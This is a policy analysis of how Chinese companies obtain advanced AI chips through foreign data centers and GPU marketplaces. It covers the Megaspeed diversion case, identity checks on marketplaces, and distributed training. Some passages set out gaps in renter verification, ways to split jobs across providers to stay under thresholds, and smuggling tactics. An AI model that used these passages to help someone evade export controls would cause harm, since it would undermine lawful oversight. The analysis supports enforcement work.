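There is no reliable public count of the chips that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent rent outside China. People familiar with their operations told the Financial Times in December 2025 that all three were training models abroad. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba have extensive data-center footprints across Southeast Asia, but gives no chip count for either. Estimates of the scale therefore have to rely on individual deals and spending.

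The largest reported deal was between Tencent and the American cloud company Oracle. In October 2026 news outlets reported a five-year, $7 billion lease for about 100,000 advanced chips in Oracle's Southeast Asian data centers, with an estimated 30% payable upfront. That would be more than 40 times as many chips as INF Tech rented. The price works out to about $1.60 per chip-hour, roughly half of what Datasection was charging, so the lease may have covered older chips, or 100,000 may have been the maximum. Patrizio (2026), in *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*, reported that Oracle had signed, but EconoTimes' *Oracle Drops Proposed $7 Billion Tencent AI Chip Lease After U.S. Concerns* (2026) describes the deal as a proposal for "as many as" 100,000 chips.

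Tencent also appears to be spending heavily on capacity. It reported capital expenditure of 53 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, up 176% from a year earlier. ChinaTechNews attributes the rise mainly to advance payments for AI computing and data-center infrastructure. The figure does not separate rented chips from owned ones, or foreign sites from domestic ones.

Evidence from Thailand is weaker. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused the Chinese AI company Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers accessed through Thailand. Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule* (2026) notes that nobody has adjudicated this allegation.

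There are forecasts for Malaysia but no count of rented chips. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026), a Korean report on the new US rule, cites Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, who expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asia. Ong thinks Malaysia could be hit especially hard and that Thailand and Indonesia could be affected too. This implies Chinese tenants are an important part of the market there.

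### The contracts since November 2026

The Oracle deal ended about two weeks before the new US rule took effect. According to *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), Oracle cancelled it under pressure from the Trump administration. Two people familiar with the plan told EconoTimes that it ended after US officials raised concerns. Tencent was dealing with an American company under its own name, so officials could press Oracle to drop the deal without any new verification requirement. It would have been harder to press an unnamed overseas owner that was selling to Inno Japan.

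The most important date for rentals that were already running is February 17, 2027. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers already providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China must obtain a license within 90 days of the rule taking effect, or face restrictions on future exports. INF Tech's 2,304 chips and the clusters that Datasection planned all look large enough to exceed the rule's threshold. Reports on the rule's effects have focused on the largest Chinese companies, and it remains unclear what will happen to the Jakarta contract.

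Datasection's contracts let it cancel if US rules on China tightened, according to MEXC. In December 2025, before the delays in Japan and Australia, Ishihara said that the company would easily find other customers in that case and might have to stop operations for about a week. A replacement customer would have to accept a cluster that Datasection had designed, and in one case relocated, for someone else.

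The Chinese companies have confirmed some effects themselves. On November 19 Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centers abroad and said it was still assessing the consequences (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, called the restrictions "unfortunate" and admitted that the company's next AI model would take longer to train (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Lau's admission is stronger evidence that Tencent depended on foreign capacity than anything the anonymous sources provided, although it does not identify the data centers.

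Four people told Reuters that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to a December 2 Slashdot post, *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026).

Bloomberg reported on November 25 that four loans totaling $7.8 billion, for Asian data centers serving the same three companies, were delayed, under extra review or short of lenders. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, adds that no deal had been reported cancelled and that banks were demanding export-control clauses before lending. Banks now have a financial reason to ask who the tenant's own customers are, because a data center with a forbidden end user could lose its supply of chips and fail to repay its loan.

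## Megaspeed and the problem of knowing who controls a data-center operator

Indosat belongs to a well-known telecoms group and Datasection publishes accounts as a listed company, so outsiders can find out who controls them. They have found it much harder to establish who controls Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips. Megaspeed bought its chips, becoming Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, so the most important identity check was the one its suppliers carried out before selling to it.

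US officials have suspected Megaspeed of giving Chinese companies remote access to its chips and of letting chips be moved to China. Remote access was generally legal until November 2026, but moving the chips to China required a US license. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) found no report of criminal charges against the company as of November 24.

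### From gaming company to chip buyer

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its current name in March 2023, according to *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne based on company filings. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (October 2025). Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* says the gaming company had ties to the Chinese state.

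Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of the company's creation, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). "Creation" here presumably means the company's relaunch in 2023. Four days is long enough to confirm that a company exists and identify its directors. There was probably little else to check, since Megaspeed had no revenue in 2023.

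Megaspeed's purchases grew very quickly. The New York Times found that a Malaysian subsidiary bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products, mostly from the American branch of a Chinese company. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* identifies the seller as Aivres, which also sold Indosat its servers. In December 2025 Bloomberg published a larger total based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, Crypto News Navigator's summary of that investigation, reports that Megaspeed had imported 136,000 GPUs worth at least $4.6 billion since 2023. Thairath Online adds that more than half were Blackwell chips. Megaspeed's total imports were about 59 times the size of INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta.

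Megaspeed operated mainly in Malaysia, through its subsidiary Speedmatrix, and in Indonesia. It also has a Thai company. When Soeriaatmadja (2026) visited the Indonesian subsidiary's registered address in Jakarta for *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, the company was not on the building's tenant list. It was using the office of another data-center business, MettaDC, where an employee said that Megaspeed also rented space in an industrial estate outside the city.

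### Who controlled the buyer

If Megaspeed had an ultimate parent in China, its suppliers needed a license even for chips that never left Malaysia, under the same rule that applied to INF Tech. The filings name a single shareholder, a Singapore company called Swiftdata, which has the same two officers as Megaspeed, both Singapore citizens. Swiftdata was founded in October 2023, so it became the owner around the time the rule took effect, or later. The timing may be a coincidence, since the business was separating from its former owner that year anyway.

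A check of the registered officers could also have missed the person running the company. Media reports cited by AsiaOne say that Alice Huang (Huang Le in Chinese) stopped being Megaspeed's managing director in late 2023. But a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice departments, published by the Department of Justice (2026), describes her as chief executive at the time of an inspection in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. These accounts may be compatible, because a person can run a company without a seat on its board, and an accurate list of directors would then have omitted her.

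Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Even if that is true of the shares, people can also control a company through its debts or its main contracts, and a supplier who read Megaspeed's accounts had good reason to ask about both. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, although it spent only $844,555 of cash on investments in 2024 and had raised $10 million from financing the year before. Megaspeed probably obtained most of its equipment on credit or through leases, or somebody else paid for it. Anyone who extended billions of dollars of credit to a company with almost no history may have had considerable influence over it.

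Beneficial-ownership checks would have helped only if they traced ownership past Swiftdata to the individuals behind it, and they might still have missed a lender or a major customer. This is a harder version of the problem with NowNaw, because the hidden party at Megaspeed, if there was one, could have been an owner, a lender, a customer or a manager.

### Renting to Chinese companies

Megaspeed leased Nvidia capacity to Alibaba at many of its sites in Southeast Asia, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of the Bloomberg investigation. In reply, Nvidia's spokesperson did not dispute the leases and said Megaspeed's services were permitted cloud activity. Megaspeed said at the time, in a statement carried by MEXC, that it followed all applicable regulations, including US export controls.

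The reporting leaves little doubt that a Chinese company was a customer, but is less clear about how much of the capacity Alibaba used or whether it passed any on to others. As with INF Tech, the useful records would have been the leases and account logs rather than the location of the chips.

When BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List in November 2026, it also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that CNBC, citing Reuters, described as an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights. According to Bot Mutiny, the rule does not name Apex's parent. The listing suggests that officials see a connection between Apex and Megaspeed, but it does not establish that Apex was Megaspeed's tenant. If it was, a check of the tenant's registration alone would have found another Singapore company,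 and finding the link to China would have required identifying the ultimate parent.

### Moving chips to China

Suspicion of diversion began with a mismatch between the number of chips Megaspeed had imported and the capacity of the data centers it had disclosed. Bloomberg compared the two and found far more chips than the sites seemed to need.

Megaspeed's accounts are weak evidence for the same conclusion. At the $3.09 per chip-hour that Datasection charged, Megaspeed's 2024 revenue of $294 million equals the rent on about 10,800 chips for the full year. Its $3 billion of assets would have bought nearly 90,000 chips at the average price in the customs records. The gap could have innocent explanations, since some of the assets may not have been chips, and chips that arrived late in the year would have earned little that year. A landlord's power records would be better evidence, because they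 would show whether the machines were running.

Several organizations have tried to check in person:

| When | Who | Where | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | BIS | Megaspeed's Malaysian site | Officials became more concerned |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean police | "At Megaspeed", probably in Singapore | Agents interviewed Alice Huang |
| Early 2026 | Indonesian police, at the FBI's request | Megaspeed's Indonesian premises | Server racks but no GPUs |
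| Announced November 2026 | An American law firm hired by Megaspeed | All of Megaspeed's GPUs | A "comprehensive census", with no result yet reported |

Neither the joint statement nor the Entity List rule gives the number of the 136,000 chips that anybody has accounted for. The June 2025 inspection is the best documented, but Singaporean police have no authority in Malaysia or Indonesia, where customs recorded the chips. New York Times reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office found only two employees. Agents could question managers and examine contracts there, but they could not have counted the chips.

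After the Indonesian search, an anonymous senior official told Soeriaatmadja that the racks appeared never to have been unpacked, that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had then been sent to China, possibly by private jet. The police would not comment. It also matters which premises the officers searched, because nobody would expect to find thousands of GPUs in an office. Soeriaatmadja describes an office search, but also asked the police about Megaspeed's space in the industrial estate.

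The quantities Megaspeed imported are hard to reconcile with transport by private jet. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, so Megaspeed's Blackwell imports would weigh about 1,400 tonnes as complete racks. If private jets were used, they probably carried loose components or a small share of the total.

### The rack in Shanghai

Stronger evidence that Blackwell chips reached China came from loan documents. On November 27, 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. Shuoyao had pledged a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips to a bank as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), and the filing included the rack's serial number. Shanghai Kezhan described a GB200 server in documents for a loan of 90 million yuan. These details appear in *Технологія Nvidia Blackwell,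 що використовується на китайському майданчику, пов'язана з Еліс Хуан* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's report.

Bloomberg traced the GB300 rack to Gigabyte, which builds servers with Nvidia chips. Gigabyte then said it had shipped the machine to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). If both the filing and Gigabyte are right, somebody moved at least 72 restricted chips from Malaysia to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in 2025 that such systems were too big to smuggle.

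This is not yet proof against Megaspeed. A delivery to Malaysia does not make Megaspeed the buyer, and most of the purchases that The New York Times traced came from a different server company. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", as Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, reports. The documents also cover a tiny part of the suspected total. One rack is about 0.05% of the chips that Megaspeed imported. (The loan was more than four times what Indosat paid per rack, so either the rack was worth much more in China or other assets secured the loan as well.)

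A bank records a machine's serial number so that it knows exactly which machine it can seize if the borrower stops paying. That record turned out to be more useful than anything the inspectors have made public, because a manufacturer can match the serial number to the destination on its shipping papers.

### What a site inspection can establish

An inspector can count chips, read their serial numbers and see whether they are running. This works well for a buyer with one data center and a complete list of purchases. Megaspeed had operations in several countries, rented space from other companies and bought through server makers, so an inspector first had to know which buildings to visit and how many chips to expect. Nvidia may not have had a full list of Megaspeed's purchases, because it sells most of its data-center GPUs through intermediaries.

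An inspection also establishes only which chips were present on the day of the visit. Tom's Hardware reports that US authorities have uncovered cases of smugglers removing chips from servers after an inspection. Missing chips may be in China, but they could also be in a warehouse or at a site the inspector did not know about.

An inspector cannot tell who is using a rack remotely by looking at it, and has to ask the operator for its leases and logs. The operator decides how complete those records are unless the inspector can compel it to hand them over. BIS could examine Megaspeed in Singapore only alongside local police. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, and its police are investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of Singaporean law.

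Megaspeed said in November 2026 that it had cooperated with US inspections. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the law firm Megaspeed hired will also verify its export-control practices. A census of Megaspeed's GPUs with serial numbers and locations could settle much of the dispute about diversion if someone compared it with the sellers' records, but a total from Megaspeed without those details would settle much less.

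### The November 2026 disclosures

Megaspeed shows why verifying a data-center operator's registration may not reveal who controls it. The Singapore-based company was spun off from the Chinese gaming company 7Road in 2023 and became a large buyer of Nvidia chips, which it placed in data centers in Southeast Asia. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia said that it had found no evidence of chip diversion and that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China. Customer verification would therefore need to examine an operator's owners, funding and end users, as well as where it is incorporated.

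The joint statement of November 17 gave the first official timeline. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. Commerce had paused its own inquiry at Justice's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

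When Nvidia's spokesperson said in December 2025 that the company had found no evidence of diversion, Nvidia had already been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for six months. The two positions are consistent if Nvidia stopped selling as a precaution, but the public heard only that no evidence had been found. It is unclear how far the list bound server makers such as Aivres, which were the companies selling directly to Megaspeed.

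The government's own public warning came 17 months after the inspection, on November 23, 2026, when BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Sellers now need a license to supply them with anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse. The rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but does not state that any of them has diverted a chip. Senator Maria Cantwell had already challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

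Within days, DayOne, a large data-center company, cut ties with Speedmatrix because of the listing, as Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported on December 3. That may make diversion harder, but it could also make existing chips harder to trace if Speedmatrix has to move them.

The inquiries remain open. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on November 24 that investigations into Megaspeed were continuing. Three U.S. House committees planned to interview Jensen Huang around the beginning of December, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026).

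### The four questions for Megaspeed

The answers for the two suspicions differ greatly, so the table shows them side by side. The right-hand column uses the Shanghai rack because it is the only specific machine anyone has publicly traced.

| Question | Rentals to Alibaba | The Shanghai rack |
|---|---|---|
| Who was the account holder? | Alibaba or a subsidiary, as Megaspeed's tenant | Whoever bought the rack for delivery to Malaysia |
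| Who was the end user? | Probably Alibaba | Shuoyao or its customers |
| What would each check have reported? | Customer verification: a Chinese tenant, if Megaspeed checked the ultimate parent. Location attestation: chips in their declared countries | Customer verification: the buyer, with no sign of a later move. Location attestation: a chip in China that should have been in Malaysia |
| Was it forbidden at the time? | Generally not before November 19, 2026 | Yes, without a US license |

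Location attestation would therefore have directly tested the diversion claim, as long as the chips could produce the evidence and someone was collecting it. It would have worked less well on chips still in boxes, because a chip without power cannot report its location. A missing report could mean that the chip was in storage or that someone had smuggled it.

Nvidia and Aivres could not have learned from a location report whether they were selling to a company under Chinese control. Nvidia's board has since formed a committee on national security and export controls, and Nvidia is looking for a chief compliance officer. With a buyer like Megaspeed, that officer would need to find out who makes the decisions, who is paying for the chips and which tenants they are for, none of which the company's registration papers would have shown.

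## GPU marketplaces and what they know about hosts and renters

Megaspeed's orders were worth billions of dollars, so its suppliers could have paid for months of investigation, but a new customer of a GPU marketplace may spend only $5. The platform often asks such a customer only for an email address and a payment. It also has to deal with the host, who supplies the machine and is also a stranger.

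Whether these light checks matter depends on how much computing power a renter can get by passing them. Training one of the largest models takes far more chips than a marketplace rents to someone who has given only an email address, but running or adapting an existing model may take only one server.

### A rental, step by step

Vast.ai, a marketplace with more than 10,000 listings, handles a rental as follows:

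1. The host opens an account, accepts a hosting agreement and installs Vast.ai's software on its server. It lists the server with a price and an end date, and can offer the GPUs together or in smaller groups, so several renters may share one machine.
2. Vast.ai's software tests the machine and labels it "verified" if it performs well enough. The label describes the hardware and doesn't mean that anyone has checked the host's identity.
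3. The renter confirms an email address, adds at least $5 of credit and picks a machine.
4. The host's machine starts a container, which holds the renter's software and keeps it apart from other renters' work. The renter logs in over the internet and runs whatever it likes.
5. Vast.ai deducts the rent from the renter's credit and stops the container when the credit runs out. It pays the host weekly through services such as PayPal, Wise or Stripe, after an initial wait of about two weeks.

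The platform learns the renter's email address, which chips they rented and when, and the network address they connected from. Vast.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2025) also lists names, postal addresses and phone numbers among the details the company may collect, but users only have to provide them if a feature requires it. A network address shows roughly where the connection comes from, which may not be where the user is. Vast.ai also reserves the right to look for people who use several accounts.

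The payment processor may have better evidence of the renter's identity than the marketplace does. Card details go straight to Stripe, and Vast.ai says it never sees card numbers. The bank that issued the card has normally identified the cardholder, but that person may be an employee, a contractor or a friend of the end user. Cryptocurrency payments go through BitPay or Crypto.com, so what anyone knows about the payer depends on those companies' checks.

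The host learns very little about who the renter is. Vast.ai gives hosts no established way to message renters. Renters connect directly to the host's machine, so the host can presumably see a network address. The host also controls the computer that the container runs on, so it may be able to see enough of the work to know roughly what a renter is doing, even if it doesn't know who the renter is.

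Renters know little about hosts either. When Nanos, Nishball and Patel reviewed the service in *Vast.ai*, the platform showed that their first machine was in Czechia but didn't name the provider, so they had to use its network address to guess which company ran it.

Contracts can further separate hosts from renters. On TensorDock, another marketplace, the renter makes an offer to TensorDock itself, and the hosts work under separate terms. One company may therefore accept the customer while another controls the machine.

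### What the platforms require

The platforms differ more in what they ask of hosts than in what they ask of renters:

| Platform | What it rents out | Required of renters | Required of hosts or resellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | Other people's machines | Verified email, at least $5 by card or cryptocurrency | A hosting agreement; certified data centers must also be registered businesses whose owners verify their identity |
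| Runpod | Single machines and connected clusters | A declaration about sanctions | Identity verification for all hosts, according to earlier documentation |
| SF Compute | Cluster time, including time resold by other customers | An account application, then advance payment or a card | An account and permission to resell |
| AWS Reserved Instance Marketplace | Commitments resold by AWS customers | An AWS account | Bank details, which Amazon verifies with the bank |
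| MicroDC | Other people's machines | Government ID, liveness check, email and phone | The same as for renters |

Hyperbolic, a GPU rental service, requires only a verified email address and a deposit of at least $5 through Stripe, about as little as Vast.ai requires. MicroDC demands identity documents from everyone, which shows that a marketplace can do so. But MicroDC is little known, so its example doesn't show that a large marketplace would keep its customers if it did the same.

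Runpod's position on hosts has been changing. Its Community Cloud runs on third-party machines. Documentation that may since have been withdrawn said that existing Community Cloud hosts could continue and that all of them had to complete KYC. Larger providers also had to sign separate agreements.

To keep out sanctioned users, GPU marketplaces usually rely on users' own declarations. Runpod's users declare that they are not on US sanctions lists and are not in, or controlled by anyone in, places such as Iran and North Korea, according to ConductAtlas' *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance*, a third-party summary of Runpod's terms. SF Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025) require a broader declaration that also covers the Entity List, Russia and Belarus, and anyone "acting on behalf of" a prohibited party. That wording covers front companies, but it only excludes those that answer truthfully.

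Neither promise lists China. INF Tech was not on the Entity List, so it could have made SF Compute's promise honestly. The same terms allow use of the marketplace only as US export rules permit, so a change in those rules can bar a customer without any change to the contract. The customer would then have to know that the rule applied to it, and the platform would have to know enough about the customer to recognize this too.

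SF Compute's terms also state that the company makes no warranty about the identity, character or conduct of its customers. NVIDIA's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions* similarly disclaim responsibility for whether the people and cloud companies who meet through its platform obey the law. These clauses mainly protect the companies against lawsuits. A company that uses one can still check its customers carefully, and SF Compute does put applicants through an onboarding process, though its terms don't describe it.

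**Token-based networks.** Akash, where renters can pay in cryptocurrency, has no central company that must approve each rental. A renter publishes an order, hosts bid for it, and a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers, records the lease. The ledger identifies the renter by a wallet address and doesn't require a legal name. Hosts can have an auditor vouch for their details, and renters can choose to accept only audited hosts. Outsiders can see that a lease exists but may have no name for the renter, the reverse of Amazon, which has the account holder's name but doesn't make its rentals public. It is unclear who would screen renters against sanctions lists, unless they came through a website that did its own screening.

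### Reselling reserved cluster time

SF Compute runs clusters and lets customers resell time they have reserved. In SF Compute's example, a customer has five nodes (servers, here with eight GPUs each) for two weeks but needs only two during a three-day holiday. The customer offers the other three for those days in an order book, where buyers and sellers post prices. When someone buys the time, SF Compute removes it from the seller's allocation and shuts down any of the seller's machines that the remaining allocation doesn't cover.

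On SF Compute, the seller doesn't have to give the buyer a password, unlike in the private sublease described earlier, where a tenant creates logins inside its own account. Both parties need accounts with SF Compute, so the platform can check the new user before they get access to the chips. Its terms forbid customers from renting out or sharing their access outside the marketplace. If tenants are going to sublet unused capacity anyway, a regulator should probably prefer that they do it this way.

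A sale can be split among several buyers, in pieces as small as one node for one minute. The holiday offer contains 12,960 such pieces. Few sales will be divided that finely, but a list of users made at the start of a contract could be wrong within the hour. An accurate record would have to come from the platform's transaction log.

Resale is common enough to matter. In September 2026, SF Compute reported that its customers recovered an average of 25% of their spending on computing power by reselling it. If they resold at about the price they had paid, at least a quarter of the hours they bought went to someone else. The company is still fairly small, though. eWeek's *SF Compute Raises $40M to Build Marketplace for AI Compute Capacity* (2025) reports that investors valued it at $300 million in November 2025, and SF Compute's *Development priorities* lists reselling as a preview feature.

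The order book doesn't show who uses a buyer's machines after the purchase. SF Compute's own product givemeanode buys time on the market, sells what it doesn't need and turns the rest into machines for its customers. The market account belongs to givemeanode, and only givemeanode's records could identify the end users. A less careful company could run the same kind of business.

Outside suppliers that provide a platform's capacity know even less. SF Compute's *Supplier Provided* terms, which cover such capacity and are adapted from those of the cloud company DigitalOcean, make each customer responsible for its end users and any users below them. The terms forbid customers to hide their identity. The supplier may investigate violations but does not have to. A careful customer could impose the same duties on its own customers, but the supplier would still have no list of their names.

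Amazon's older resale market checks sellers through their bank accounts. A reserved instance is a commitment to use a certain type of machine for a fixed term, and a customer that no longer needs one can sell it. According to AWS's *Sell Reserved Instances for Amazon EC2 in the Reserved Instance Marketplace*, sellers must provide the account holder's name and bank details, and verifying a new account can take two weeks. Sellers on SF Compute receive credits toward further computing, so they don't need a bank account to receive the proceeds.

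### How large a job a marketplace can supply

Runpod offers clusters of up to 64 H100 or H200 chips within minutes, billed by the hour and without a contract, according to its *Multi-node GPU clusters in the cloud*. Fast connections between the chips let a renter train a single model on all of them. On 64 chips, Heim and Egan's training run of 69 million chip-hours would take about 123 years.

Much larger clusters are available by arrangement. Runpod advertises more than 10,000 reserved GPUs with a one-month minimum commitment. SF Compute offers multi-year contracts for up to "thousands of nodes" with H100, B300 or GB300 chips. The same training run would take about nine and a half months on 10,000 H100s, which is slow but possible.

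No one would get a cluster of that size with only an email address and $5. At SF Compute's advertised average price of $2.06 per chip-hour, 10,000 chips would cost about $15 million a month, and customers arrange larger deployments with the company's staff. A platform therefore has the opportunity and the money to investigate such a customer. The remaining difficulty, which the Datasection contracts also raised, is finding out whether a well-identified customer is renting for someone else.

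Vast.ai is less suited to renting large clusters. Nanos and colleagues found that the platform offers them only on request, and they had not been able to try one. They judged it "primarily built for individual developers and hobbyists."

### Training across scattered machines

A developer could try to combine small rentals from many hosts instead of using one large cluster. The main obstacle is communication. In ordinary training, each group of chips computes changes to its copy of the model, and all the groups exchange these changes before the next step. For a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), one full set of changes takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A link of 400 gigabits per second, typical of AI clusters, can carry that in about three seconds. An internet connection of one gigabit per second needs almost 19 minutes. If each step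 takes only a few seconds of computing, the scattered chips will spend nearly all their time waiting.

DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, reduces the waiting by letting each group train alone for hundreds of steps. The groups then exchange only their total changes since they last communicated, combine them and continue from the same point. In the original experiments, eight groups did about as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Other researchers have since reduced the traffic further by rounding the numbers or sending only the most important ones.

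Two projects have used this approach to train models from scratch over the internet. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, finished INTELLECT-1 in November 2024. The model had 10 billion parameters, and its training used up to 112 H100s at a time across three continents. In March 2026 a group called Covenant AI published Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters. About 20 participants worked on it at any one time, each with eight B200s, for a total of about 160 chips. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission.

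INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B are both small next to the largest training runs. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. INTELLECT-1 was trained on about a trillion tokens and Covenant-72B on about 1.1 trillion, which gives roughly 6 × 10^22 and 5 × 10^23 operations. Heim and Egan's example of 10^26 operations is about 200 times the larger figure. Scattered training has grown quickly, but it would need to grow much more before it could replace a large cluster.

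Memory is a further limit, because in the simplest version each group needs room for the whole model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 72-billion-parameter model needs around 1.15 terabytes, which fits in the roughly 1.5 terabytes on eight B200s. A participant with one gaming card could not have kept up, and a model several times larger would have required several connected servers at each site.

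Prime Intellect's later work suggests that developers still prefer a single cluster when they can get one. The company trained INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, on 512 H200s in one cluster, even though it had already trained a model across continents.

Scattered training would make it easier to split one job among many providers, as Heim and Egan expected some customers to do. If one developer rented each machine for a run like Covenant-72B from a different host, each host would see a customer renting a single server. The job would be much smaller than those the largest companies run, and probably less efficient.

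### Fine-tuning and running models

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, takes much less computing power than creating one. Deep Cogito, an American AI company, made its 671-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning one that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already trained elsewhere. Runpod advertises that Deep Cogito "trained" the model on Runpod's clusters, which could be mistaken for frontier training.

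Running a finished model takes even less. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size occupies about 671 gigabytes of memory, and a server with eight H200s has 1,128. A person can therefore run it on a single rented server, without connecting multiple hosts. That would cost around $400 a day at SF Compute's average price, though an H200 may cost more than the average.

This is closer to what most of the Chinese institutions in the Reuters tenders wanted. At $2.06 per chip-hour, the $28,000 that Shenzhen University paid for its AWS service would now rent 64 chips for nearly nine days. Marketplaces could plausibly serve buyers like that while knowing little about who they were.

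It is less clear how much a stricter check would achieve at this size. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a Chinese university can run it on chips already in China or pay a Chinese company to run it. Refusing to rent the university a server abroad would mostly inconvenience it. A check might be more useful for tracing someone after a crime, such as a cyberattack run from a rented machine, because investigators would have a name to start from.

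### Checking the hosts

Marketplaces also have to check that hosts own the hardware they advertise. A host can claim to have an expensive GPU and install a cheap one, or list a machine that doesn't exist. Hosts have more reason to cheat when a platform pays them for connecting machines, whether or not anyone rents the machines.

io.net is a network that rewards hosts in its own cryptocurrency. In early 2024, before the currency launched, people connected fake GPUs in the hope of earning rewards. The company introduced computing tests to expose them, and in April an attacker changed the descriptions of machines shown on its site. The number of active GPUs then fell from about 600,000 to about 10,000. The drop shows that the original figure was not a reliable count of usable chips, but it is a poor measure of how many GPUs were fake, since genuine hosts also lost their connection if they hadn't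 installed a security update.

Vast.ai's current test measures the GPU's memory, the speed of connections inside the machine and its network, and then runs a short piece of real work. A host can't pass with a fake description because the machine has to complete the work, and a slower chip will take too long. Vast.ai keeps monitoring machines and removes the verified label if they develop faults. It says in its documentation that the process is entirely automatic, but on its security page it describes verified hosts as "manually tested for reliability."

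A performance test doesn't show who owns a chip or whether it has been diverted. A smuggled H100 is as fast as a legal one, so it should pass. Verifying a chip's location requires separate evidence, such as location attestation.

Vast.ai keeps records of the ownership structure, source of funds and identity of its larger hosts, the data-center partners, according to its *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*. Such records would have been most useful for Megaspeed, but these cover the companies supplying the chips, not the ones using them. The same page gives ISO 27001, a security certificate, as the minimum for these partners, while Vast.ai's *Become a Certified Data Center* says that such certificates are "not strictly required," so a customer that cares about the certificate should ask to see it.

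### The case for light checks

Platforms have good reasons not to ask every renter for a passport. A $5 deposit buys about two and a half chip-hours at SF Compute's average price, and even a cheap identity check could cost more than the platform earns from the sale. Small customers are also the most likely to give up when asked for company papers, since many are students or hobbyists who have none.

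Privacy is a more serious objection than inconvenience. A platform that collects identity documents has to protect them, and a leak would harm many people who only wanted a few hours of computing. Renters may also have confidential projects or live under governments that monitor them.

These arguments are strong for a customer who spends $5 but weak for one who spends $15 million, so the check could depend on how much computing power a customer uses. A platform could accept an email address for the first few hours, then require registration papers, the names of beneficial owners and a statement about end users once the account's use passed some limit.

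The limit would be difficult to set because customers can split their work. Suppose a regulator wanted full checks at 10,000 chip-hours a month, or about $20,600 at SF Compute's average price. If a developer could divide a job among ten platforms, the rough estimate in Tang and Tran implies a limit of 1,000 chip-hours. That is one eight-chip server running for a little over five days, and many start-ups and university laboratories would reach it. Platforms could ask for less at that level, perhaps only a company registration and the name of the end user, and keep the full checks for the largest accounts.

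## The 2024 US proposal to make resellers identify their customers

Cloud providers and GPU marketplaces have mostly been free to decide how much information to require from renters. The US Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, proposed in January 2024, would set a minimum by requiring US IaaS providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers do the same. As of December 2026, Commerce does not appear to have finalized or withdrawn the proposal, so these requirements are not in force.

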